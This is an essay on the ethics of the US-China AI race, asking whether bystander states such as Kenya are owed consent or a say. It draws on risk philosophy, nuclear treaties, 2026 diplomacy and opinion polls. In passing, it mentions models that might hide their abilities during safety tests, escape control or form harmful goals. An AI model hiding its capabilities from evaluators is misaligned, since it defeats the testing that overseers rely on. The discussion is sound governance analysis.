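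### Managing a danger and making one

Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest on purpose to deprive a larger fire of fuel. The burn may get out of control and destroy somebody's house, but that risk is part of the job. A brigade that lit fires to prove itself faster than the next town's brigade could not justify the risk in the same way, even if it was also very good at putting fires out.

The AI race involves both kinds of risk. Building a dangerous model inside a secure laboratory to find out how it fails resembles the controlled burn, but cutting tests short because a rival is about to release a model does not. A defender of racing may treat the two kinds as one by comparing the present race with a world in which nobody manages AI at all. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe in that world would be 10%, that management by the two leading states would halve it,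 and that competition between them adds three percentage points. Kenya would then face an 8% risk, which is lower than with no management but higher than the 5% it would face with management and no race. The need for management can justify the 5%, but not the three points that competition adds.

Amodei's plan suggests a reply. The rivalry cannot be separated from the management, because only a coalition with a clear lead could set safety rules that others would have to follow, and nobody gets a lead without competing for it. This might justify some of the extra risk if the leader then slowed down and used its advantage for safety. It would justify less if the leading states could get the same safety by agreeing to hold back. They are the two governments with the power to make that agreement, so they are badly placed to claim that their rivalry is unavoidable.

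Nuclear history offers little support for the claim that great powers may take risks on others' behalf. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with weapons that already existed. It let five states keep their weapons for the time being, on condition that they worked to reduce the danger, and it called for an end to the arms race "at an early date". Three of those states had already agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere.

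### When the powerful do not deliver

Critics say the nuclear powers have broken that condition. More than half a century after the treaty came into force, all five still have nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The nuclear powers answer that Article VI sets no deadline and that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Both points are true, but 12,000 warheads are still enough to kill a large part of humanity. In 2017, 122 countries, dissatisfied with the progress, voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

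In an ordinary contract, a serious breach by one side can release the other. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked the same way, the nuclear powers' failure to disarm would free the other members to build bombs. Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The others stay because the treaty still protects them from one another, and a country that left might soon face a neighbour with a bomb. So failing to meet their obligations can weaken the great powers' right to their privileges without giving other countries a useful way to end them.

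It also matters who has to act first. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states gave up the bomb at once, subject to inspection, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate disarmament later, with no deadline or inspectors. Countries that accepted American and Chinese leadership on AI in exchange for a general promise of safety would be repeating the non-nuclear states' mistake. They would do better to ask for duties with deadlines, such as outside tests before each major release, and for an independent body to confirm the results.

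### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to take on something like Bull's role. In September their regular trade negotiations included a dialogue on AI for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcement is one item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In another item, which is closer to traditional great-power management, the two presidents agreed that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and that no country may charge tolls on international waterways.

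Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither side has explained how such an agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

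These steps could benefit people far from either country, because a war between the two would hurt almost everyone. If an AI system caused a blackout in Shanghai, a quick message from Washington might stop Beijing from taking it for an attack. Bull counted this kind of crisis control among a great power's main duties. But days before the Shenzhen summit, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

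The gaps matter more to other countries than to the two governments. Neither the September list nor China's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains a limit on what developers may train or a commitment to slow down. The incident channel connects only the two governments, and neither has publicly promised to pass warnings on to other countries. If an American laboratory lost control of a model, the Chinese government might hear about it within the hour, while the Kenyan government might learn of it from the news. Gideon Rachman's *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) called the Shenzhen meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling". The meeting settled nothing important, but it showed smaller nations how much they depend on decisions made without them.

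### Whether the race meets the conditions

The great-power argument would succeed if the leading states alone could manage the danger, they took no more risk than the work required, they carried out their duties in a way others could check, and enough other states accepted them in the role.

The race partly meets the condition about ability. Washington showed with its June order to Anthropic that it can intervene, and Beijing has at least as much power over Chinese companies. It is less clear whether either government knows how to make a very powerful model safe. Their plan to compare testing methods is sensible and suggests that both still have a lot to learn.

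The race does much worse on the size of the risk. In June, Bessent said that the biggest risk to America from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he added that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). That month Trump was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). A government that reasons like this lets its rival's speed determine how much danger it accepts. China's public position is more cautious, but a Chinese company that hurries to catch up exposes Kenyans to the same sort of danger, whatever President Xi says about human control.

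The dialogue is only a few months old, so it is too early to judge the two governments' performance. But so far they have promised to talk, and they could keep that promise without making any model safer. Outsiders also cannot check what happens in the talks.

Recognition by other countries is the condition the two governments say the most about and have the least evidence for. Xi said in Shenzhen that the international community had welcomed the new relationship between the two countries, as Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, Trump said that two such strong countries should jointly lead the way to world peace. The closest other countries have come to recognizing such a role is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which 28 countries signed, including Kenya, China and the United States. It places a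 "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on those who develop the most powerful AI, but it does not give them a right to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Ryan's proposals show what it would take to earn the recognition. The UN General Assembly would start developing ways to verify what developers are doing, the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards for testing, and a body broader than any coalition would have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Ryan concedes that verification is hard. Talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. A coalition of friendly states would be quicker to set up, but it could not see inside Chinese laboratories. If the leading states accepted Ryan's terms, they would have a much better claim to act on other countries'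 behalf, and they would no longer be deciding alone.

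## The case that exposure requires consent

Even if Kenya won every reform that Ryan proposes, it could still face a danger it never agreed to. On a stricter view, nobody may put Kenyans at serious risk without their consent, which would give every exposed country a veto. Australia made a similar claim in court when fallout from French nuclear tests landed on it. Most philosophers who defend a right against risk don't go that far, because they think good enough reasons can override the right. Whether the AI race requires consent therefore depends on which reasons are good enough.

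### A right that can give way

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He avoids the problem of paralysis, where such a right would forbid almost every action, by denying that rights are absolute. Suppose you are on holiday and your neighbour will die without some of the medicine in your house. Unless you need it to stay alive, she may take it without asking, although it is yours and she will owe you for it.

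A right against risk can give way in the same way. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, and requires the benefits to outweigh that burden by a sufficient margin. The pleasure of a country drive justifies the tiny risk to people along the road. Speeding requires a better reason, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so dangerous that normally no benefit could justify it without their consent.

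Even when the benefits justify a risk, McCarthy thinks the person imposing it should normally ask for consent first, though they need not obtain it. He makes an exception where asking would be too onerous. A driver, for example, cannot find everyone she might hit. The United States and China can easily reach the world's governments, nearly all of which have missions at the United Nations. On McCarthy's view, they should therefore ask other countries even if the race is justified, and wait for their agreement if it is not.

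Kenyans might have grounds to complain about being exposed to a catastrophic risk even if the catastrophe never came. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) recounts Stephen Perry's argument that a risk is not itself a harm. If a quarter of the workers who breathe a toxin fall ill, each worker either has the fatal susceptibility or lacks it, and the 25% figure reflects only what nobody knows about them. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe rights, because people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in their health. John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that risk takes away safe options, much as a hidden trap spoils a path even for a walker who happens to miss it. A reviewer for the legal website Jotwell found this closer to a metaphor than an explanation, but it describes the AI race rather well, because Kenyans could not move away from an engineered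 virus as a family could from a dangerous factory.

According to another review on Jotwell, Oberdiek would also judge a risk by the available evidence, not by what the person imposing it believes. That matters when nobody knows the true probability. Neither the confidence of an AI lab's chief executive nor the fear of a Kenyan minister would settle how much danger Kenyans are in.

Steigleder's own test gives much the same result as Nozick's contrast between driving and an unusually dangerous factory. If a general permission to impose a risk would do too much damage to the people exposed, whoever imposes it needs sufficient reasons. The few companies training the most powerful models would presumably need such reasons.

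### Hansson's exception

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) revises a series of simple rules to find when the right not to be exposed to risk is overridden. If a risk were acceptable whenever its total benefits exceeded its total dangers, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers elsewhere. If each person had to gain from each risk, anyone in Stockholm could stop strangers from driving there. A rule that let people impose the same risk on each other would permit driving, but it wouldn't cover exchanges of different risks, so Hansson allows those too. For example, you might live beside a factory whose product you never use, while a stranger lives beside a factory that makes something you do use.

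Such an exchange could still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class is protected while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule excludes this by allowing a person to be put at risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The AI race might meet the part of Hansson's rule about advantage. The race alone could worsen a Kenyan's prospects, but the rule counts everything Kenyans gain from the whole system of risk-taking, including other foreign technology. The race is less likely to meet the part about fairness. It resembles the society with two classes, because Kenyans share the danger of a catastrophe while most of the profits, and all of the control, go to the United States and China. A forum post, *The perpetual technological cage* (2026), raises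 the same objection. Its author might accept some risk from a superintelligence that benefited all humanity, but expects one or both of the racing states to keep the benefits.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary and does not define a fair share, so a racing state could argue that a small share is fair, but it would first have to promise one. A treaty that guaranteed poor countries access to new medicines would bring the race closer to the exception, and if the whole arrangement became fair, Kenya's right would no longer rule out the race. Hansson also requires a racing state to justify the risk to each person exposed, such as a farmer in Kisumu who may never see the gains, and not just show that humanity will gain on average.

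### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applies the question of consent directly to AI companies. He begins by imagining that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which any sane passenger would decline because it would save only five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

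Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. Häggström thinks Altman had more reason for restraint because nobody knew the probability of disaster, the stakes were vastly greater, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he put at risk. The point about stakes is open to dispute, because AI might bring much more than the five minutes the driver would save, as Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests.

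Governments and companies have gone ahead with new technologies while still unsure of the risks. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. In 2023, OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 technical report that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources. It called for further research into the risk but released the model anyway.

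Häggström does not demand zero risk, and he would ignore a chance of 10⁻³⁰. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously but does not treat as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction at which they would let AI development continue. Aaronson sets his at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name his own but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well over 10%.

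He also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If each release carries an independent chance *q* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 2% each, 35 releases give about a 51% chance. Real releases are not independent, since similar models share flaws and surviving one release is some evidence about the next, so the total could be much lower. But Aaronson meant his 2% to cover AI development as a whole, and staying within it over 35 releases would limit each release to a risk of about 1 in 1,700. Risks also add up across countries. If the United States and China each accepted a 2% risk, everyone else would face nearly 4%.

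Häggström wants developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it, and he doubts that current tests can prove this. No set of tests covers every situation, a clever model might hide its abilities, and staff have to run a model before they can test it. He suspects the companies press on partly because each expects someone else to build the technology anyway, but he doesn't accept that as an excuse.

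Häggström is more hesitant about consent itself. It seems wrong to him for Altman to risk his life without asking him, but the medical rule of informed consent does not carry over easily to whole societies. Giving every person a veto would stop projects that affect many people, yet without one some people would be exposed with no right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call that informed consent. Häggström asks instead for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not see this happening at present. It would also give people in nonparticipating countries no say, since Kenyans, for example, could not vote in an American election about AI.

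### What a veto would do

If states rather than individuals held the veto, the racing states would need every other government to agree. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 1% chance of refusing, they would all agree only about 14% of the time (0.99¹⁹³). With a 0.1% chance of refusal, they would all agree about 82% of the time. Governments often follow their allies and neighbours, which makes unanimity somewhat more likely than in this calculation, but one determined government could still prevent it.

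A government might also refuse in order to be paid. If the race were worth $1 trillion to the two racing states, and each of the other 191 demanded 1% of that for its agreement, the demands would total $1.91 trillion. This *hold-out problem* can block even a project that would leave everyone better off.

Some refusals are sincere rather than bargaining tactics. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interests once the harm from losing control is great enough. A bystander that expects few of the benefits would favor a moratorium at a lower level of harm than a racing state would. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is afraid or seeking concessions, since it has reason to describe the danger as intolerable in either case.

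A veto would also give the most cautious country power over all the others. If Kenya's refusal stopped the race, a dying patient in Brazil who would gladly have accepted the risk might lose a cure. Defenders of the veto can use McCarthy's medicine cabinet example to reply that the patient's need, though real, does not entitle anyone to take what Kenyans need to stay alive. This reply is strongest when the danger to Kenyans is large, but an absolute veto would apply even when the danger is tiny and the patient has the stronger claim.

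A universal veto would suit each racing state in one respect, because Washington and Beijing could each use it to stop the other.

### Thresholds, majorities and imagined agreement

One way to avoid deadlock is to require consent only above a certain level of risk. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits on the risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that limits above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He is describing the levels people accept, not recommending them. By this standard, AI is far too dangerous if the experts are roughly right. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's lowest median estimate, 0.08% by 2030, gives each person at least a 1 in 12,500 chance of death if the danger is spread evenly, which is eight times the higher of the two common limits.

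But a threshold has little use if nobody can measure the risk. Even with chemicals, Hansson notes, studies of human populations may fail to detect an added lifetime risk of death as large as 1 in 100. AI has no record of catastrophes to study, so a developer could always claim to be under the limit.

Thresholds also encourage people to divide risks. In McCarthy's example, a man can dump a chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or in a river, giving a million people a one-in-a-million chance each. A limit between those two probabilities would forbid the first choice and permit the second, even though the second would kill one person on average. An AI company could divide a dangerous programme into many releases, each just below the threshold.

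Whether it is wrong to impose a risk may depend on more than its probability. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith imagines a man who picks a revolver from a huge collection, only one of them loaded, and fires it at a sleeping stranger. With enough revolvers, he is less likely to kill the stranger than someone making toast is to burn down a neighbour's home, yet firing is plainly wrong. It would be just as wrong if his toaster were broken and he fired only because someone had offered him toast to do it, so bad intentions do not explain the difference. Smith proposes to consider how abnormal the harm would be as well as how probable. A death from the shot would be less abnormal than a fire from the toaster, because a loaded revolver is working normally when it fires, whereas a toaster that starts a fire has malfunctioned. If ordinary training can produce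 a model with harmful goals, as many researchers fear, then loss of control is more like the shooting than the toaster fire.

In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) finds serious practical problems both with thresholds and with the alternative of treating every risk as an infringement that calls for compensation. He concludes that without an adequate threshold, paralysis seems fatal to the right. His criticism weakens a general theory of risk more than it weakens the complaint about AI, because people can agree that a risk is too high without agreeing on the exact threshold. For example, people who disagree about the right speed limit outside a school can still agree that 200 kilometres an hour is too fast.

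A supermajority rule would deal with hold-outs more directly. If each of the 193 states had a one-in-four chance of refusing, again independently, two-thirds of them would still agree more than 99% of the time. But votes by states are a crude measure of what people want, since Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 inhabitants would count for as much as India's 1.4 billion. The outvoted countries would also still not have consented to the risk, though they might have consented to the voting rule, as they did when they joined the UN, whose Charter can bind a member to amendments it opposed. No comparable rule exists for AI, so governments would first have to agree on one.

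Some philosophers appeal instead to *hypothetical consent*, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that reasonable people use different rules for deciding under uncertainty. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing the principles of their society should guard against the worst outcome, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they should maximise their average prospects. Rawls's rule would probably reject any real chance of extinction, and Harsanyi's might accept one for a large enough gain. The answer therefore depends largely on which rule the theorist picks. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious, but Kenya's government is able to give or refuse actual consent.

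*Tacit consent* is agreement that people show by their conduct. A state in the AI race might claim that the many millions of people who use chatbots have tacitly consented to the race's risks. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked a similar argument about government, writing that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by failing to jump into the sea. A Kenyan student can give up ChatGPT more easily than that man can leave the ship, but giving it up would not protect her from a catastrophe, so her use of it is at most consent to the product's terms.

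### Who could agree for a country

Getting consent from every person is practically impossible. If each of the 6.5 billion people outside the racing states had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 0.15%. International law relies on the consent of governments instead. When a state validly consents to another state's act, the act generally does not wrong the consenting state, as long as it stays within the limits of that consent. Governments also routinely accept risks on behalf of their citizens, for example when they license nuclear reactors.

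Citizens can usually vote out a government that accepts a bad risk, but that remedy is useless after a global catastrophe and nearly useless after a company has published a dangerous model that anyone can copy. Unlike a patient in a medical trial, who can withdraw halfway through, a country could not withdraw from the effects of such a model. A minister's signature therefore seems too little for such a decision. A parliamentary vote after public debate, or a referendum, would carry more weight, and the consent should cover specified work rather than whatever developers do next.

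A dictatorship's consent is worth much less. A ruler might agree in exchange for chips, aid or military protection, keep the rewards, and leave most of the danger to people who cannot remove him. He would die in an extinction like everyone else, but an AI-assisted attack that shut down public hospitals would endanger him less than them. His signature may be legally valid, but it gives a racing state little evidence that the people exposed have agreed. The same doubt applies to consent given under foreign rule.

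A dictator's refusal to accept the risk deserves more respect than his agreement, because only agreement gives away his people's right not to be exposed to it. But if only free peoples can consent, no race could be legitimate while dictatorships exist, however safe and generous it became. It seems more reasonable to look for other evidence of what people in these countries want, and to require stricter safety and fairer terms where that evidence is weak. China's own citizens are in this position too, since they cannot vote out the government that is racing.

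Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, thinks the public would refuse to let companies build superintelligence if asked. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in Truthdig in September 2026, Torres calls building it without people's permission tyranny. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, but the company never did. Torres compares this to a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to arrest the company's managers, and national borders would hardly matter.

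The article sometimes calls for permission, which implies a veto, and sometimes only for a say in the decision. It treats humanity as a single public, so it does not explain what should happen if Americans agreed and Kenyans refused. The evidence that the public would refuse comes largely from American surveys about jobs and everyday uses of AI.

### What surveys show

Public agreement became an explicit demand in October 2025, when Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and many others signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the text, which would keep the ban until there was a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". One signatory, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, describes the second condition as widespread public consent. Buy-in is weaker than consent, because a majority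 can provide it while the rest object. The text also does not specify which country's public must agree.

The most direct polling comes from the United States, one of the racing states. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults surveyed in autumn 2025 opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or at all, while only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, according to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute campaigns against the race, and the 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and people who never would.

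Poll results depend heavily on the options offered. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, most of whom preferred safety measures to an outright ban or almost no rules. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that YouGov asked 2,344 adults in Britain, a bystander on most counts, about a ban on "smarter-than-human" models, and 60% were in favour. Even more of them, 87%, wanted laws requiring developers to prove a system safe before releasing it, which is compatible with supporting a ban.

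Surveys that cover many countries measure attitudes to AI, but not whether people consent to its risks. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 28,333 adults outside the United States, as well as Americans, how concerned or excited they were about AI and whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States or China to regulate it. Someone could trust Washington to regulate chatbots and still object to superintelligence. In June 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. But people who worry about a technology may still accept it.

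Other results suggest a preference for rules over bans. A 2023 survey for Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found wide support in nine rich countries for safety tests of powerful AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that a 2026 Mandate poll of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries found more demand for regulation than for prohibition. In five of the European countries, between 41% and 45% were neutral or unsure. Stanford HAI also cites Ipsos surveys in 30 countries, which found that in many of them the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025.

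These surveys support neither Torres's confidence that the world would vote to stop nor any claim by a racing state that the world has agreed. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a catalogue of such surveys, lists five questions about banning superintelligence, all asked by one organisation in one country. A useful poll of bystanders would describe the possible benefits and the range of expert forecasts, then ask Kenyans, Indonesians and Brazilians whether developers abroad should go ahead, wait for proof of safety, or stop. Each government could learn from the answers what its people wanted it to demand, but the answers could not replace the government's own consent.

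## The case that exposed states are owed a say

A country with no right to forbid the AI race could still have a right to a say in it. A right to a say avoids the hold-out problem, because it would not let a single government block the race and then sell its agreement. But it still needs a justification, since the United States might listen to Kenya out of courtesy, or because Kenyan officials know something useful, without owing Kenya a hearing.

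Good results would not settle whether exposed states are owed a say. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) argues that people who judge AI governance only by its outcomes risk overlooking whether its procedures are legitimate. The heating engineer's neighbours could likewise object to how the decision was made even if the boiler worked perfectly. But they lived in the building, and it is harder to explain why people outside a country should have any part in its decisions.

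### Affected by a decision or subject to it

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It explains why a town planning a sewage works on its boundary should hear from the people living just on the other side. The principle seems to give the whole world a say in AI. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) reason that AI affects everyone, so its development should arguably be democratically controlled. They add that the details depend on why one values democracy.

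The principle may give a say to too many people. American interest rates affect Kenyan farmers, and nobody offers those farmers a vote at the Federal Reserve. In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed that a decision's actual effects can't determine who may vote on it, because those effects depend on how the vote turns out. An American vote to continue training large models would endanger all Kenyans, but a vote to stop would endanger none, and they would then seem to have had no right to take part. Goodin concluded that a coherent version of the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which gives almost everybody a vote on almost everything. That sounds absurd for interest rates, but less so for a technology that might kill a tenth of humanity, because nobody can know in advance who would die.

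Nozick raised a different kind of objection. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice matters enormously to each of them, but none gets a vote. Kenyans are in a different position from the suitors because they have a claim to their own lives, while the suitors have no claim to marry her. The principle is easier to defend if it covers only serious interests that people already have a right to see protected. This narrower version would exclude most effects of American interest rates but still cover a catastrophe.

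A rival view, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say only to people over whom the decision-maker claims authority, usually by making laws they must obey. Suppose an exploding boiler in the block of flats could also break windows in the building next door. The residents' association makes no rules for that building, so its occupants could demand new windows but could not attend the meeting. Similarly, the US government gives orders to Anthropic but not to Kenyans, so on this view it might owe Kenyans care or compensation, but no part in the decision.

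It is doubtful that an AI risk could count as a kind of subjection. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the related question of who should choose the values that developers build into AI systems. Steingrüber and Baum think the best principled argument for letting the public choose is that it prevents illegitimate coercion, but defenders of this argument must first show that an AI's values can coerce anyone. Kenya would have a similar difficulty, because putting people at risk of death is not the same as ordering them to do something. An AI system that took over a country's institutions would certainly subject people to its power, but it would then be too late for a say to help them.

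The all-subjected principle also has an odd result. A foreign government that fined every Kenyan one shilling would owe them a say, while one that exposed each of them to a 1 in 200 chance of death would not. People under an authority are owed a say partly because it can harm them so much, and a large enough risk can harm them as much. Steingrüber and Baum also give a reason to care who decides. When reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right, experts cannot justify a decision simply by showing that it is correct. The race involves such a disagreement, because two people who agreed on the odds of catastrophe could still differ over how much danger a cure for cancer is worth.

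### Power over other people's safety

A second argument for giving exposed states a say concerns power and does not depend on how a decision turns out. Philip Pettit and other *republican* philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, think that being left alone is not enough to make a person free. An enslaved man with a kind master may do as he likes, but the master could change his mind at any time. The man suffers *domination*, which means that someone else has a power to interfere with him or impose risk on him that he does not control.

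Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use this idea to explain why imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that a company was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose parents complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the trial. Developers had moved tests to Arizona from states with stricter rules, such as California. Although the car missed the boy, Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company wronged the family, because it decided how safe their street would be and they had no effective way to challenge that decision.

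Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that dominating risks have three features, the first of which is a difference in power. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, contractors sent cleaners into offices that infected people had used, without telling the cleaners, who could not easily have done the same to their bosses. Kenya likewise cannot expose Americans to a comparable danger. The United States and China can endanger each other, but Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that equals can also dominate one another, as two drunk drivers do when they meet on the road. The two countries therefore have complaints against each other, and Kenya has a complaint against both.

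Another feature is dependency, which they measure by how hard it is to get away. A worker depends more on her boss if leaving would mean losing her home than if she could easily find another job. Kenya could refuse to buy American and Chinese models, but it could not put itself out of reach of an engineered virus.

The last feature, arbitrariness, is the most open to dispute. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will and with impunity, unchecked by the people under it. Kenyans do not control the American voters and courts that restrain American companies. A defender of the United States could reply that a catastrophe would hurt Americans too, but sharing a danger does not make anyone accountable for it. A reckless driver's passengers cannot make him slow down, even though he might also die in the crash. Domination also comes in degrees. A country that supplies essential chips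 or machinery has some bargaining power, so the racing states dominate it less than they dominate Kenya.

If this is right, the racing states cannot fully answer the complaint by behaving well. Anthropic may have made Kenyans safer when it held back Mythos, but it could have decided otherwise, and no Kenyan could have held it to its decision.

People in this position often try to stay in favour with whoever has power over them, which Maheshwari and Nyholm call *ingratiation*. Governments that want access to American AI have shown something similar. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* on a private meeting of policy specialists that July. Speakers there said many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with chip and mineral supplies, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to leading American models.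 These members were worried about losing a product rather than about surviving a catastrophe, but a government anxious to keep its access might also hesitate to complain about the risks of the AI race.

Domination may seem to be everywhere, since even a person who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this counts a little against the game but that its benefits outweigh it. A racing state could use the same reasoning to argue that curing cancer would outweigh the domination of Kenya. But the United States could pursue the cure and still give Kenya a hearing. To justify refusing one, it would have to show that listening is too great a burden, which is much harder than defending the cure.

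The same argument counts against a veto, which would leave the dying patient in Brazil dependent on a Kenyan decision that no Brazilian controlled. Freedom from domination therefore supports sharing control. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people at risk a role in the decision and a chance to contest it, but they leave the design of the procedure to others.

### What each form of say would require

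A say can be anything from a warning to a vote. The forms below run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form of say | What a racing state would have to do | What an exposed state still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warn other governments before dangerous training or a major release, and promptly after an accident | Check that the warning is true and complete |
| Access to evidence | Share test results and let outside experts question them | Make the racing state respond to its worries |
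| Consultation | Invite objections while plans can still change, and answer them in writing | Take part in the final decision |
| A seat | Admit other countries' representatives to the body that sets safety limits | Win if the body needs the racing states' agreement |
| A vote | Obey limits that a large enough majority adopts, even after voting against them | Stop the work alone |

Giving other governments notice of a new model would add very little burden. Under an American executive order of June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, developers may voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access to a leading model before release. US officials could alert other governments during that period without delaying the release.

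Sharing evidence is harder, because the results of a test on biological weapons might help somebody build one. A small group of inspectors could see such results on other countries' behalf. The value of consultation depends on its timing. A company that asks for objections after training a model can still change its release plans, but it has already run the risk that the model would escape or that a spy would steal it.

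Counting votes by population would give China about 17% and the United States about 4%, which Washington would never accept, while counting by country would favour tiny states. For many of its laws, the European Union combines the two methods by requiring the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Under a worldwide version of that rule, China and the United States could not block a decision by themselves, because together they have only about 21% of the world's population.

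Companies could offer some of these things without waiting for governments. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept that firms may strengthen transparency and accountability, but deny that they have the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic. OpenAI's abandoned plan for an elected governance board is one reason for doubt, because a company that creates such a board can also drop it. In a later chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) argue for robust legal frameworks that let the people affected by AI influence its regulation. On their view, a racing state would have to accept binding rules as well as improve its conduct.

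### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The United Nations has begun to provide evidence and consultation. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel.

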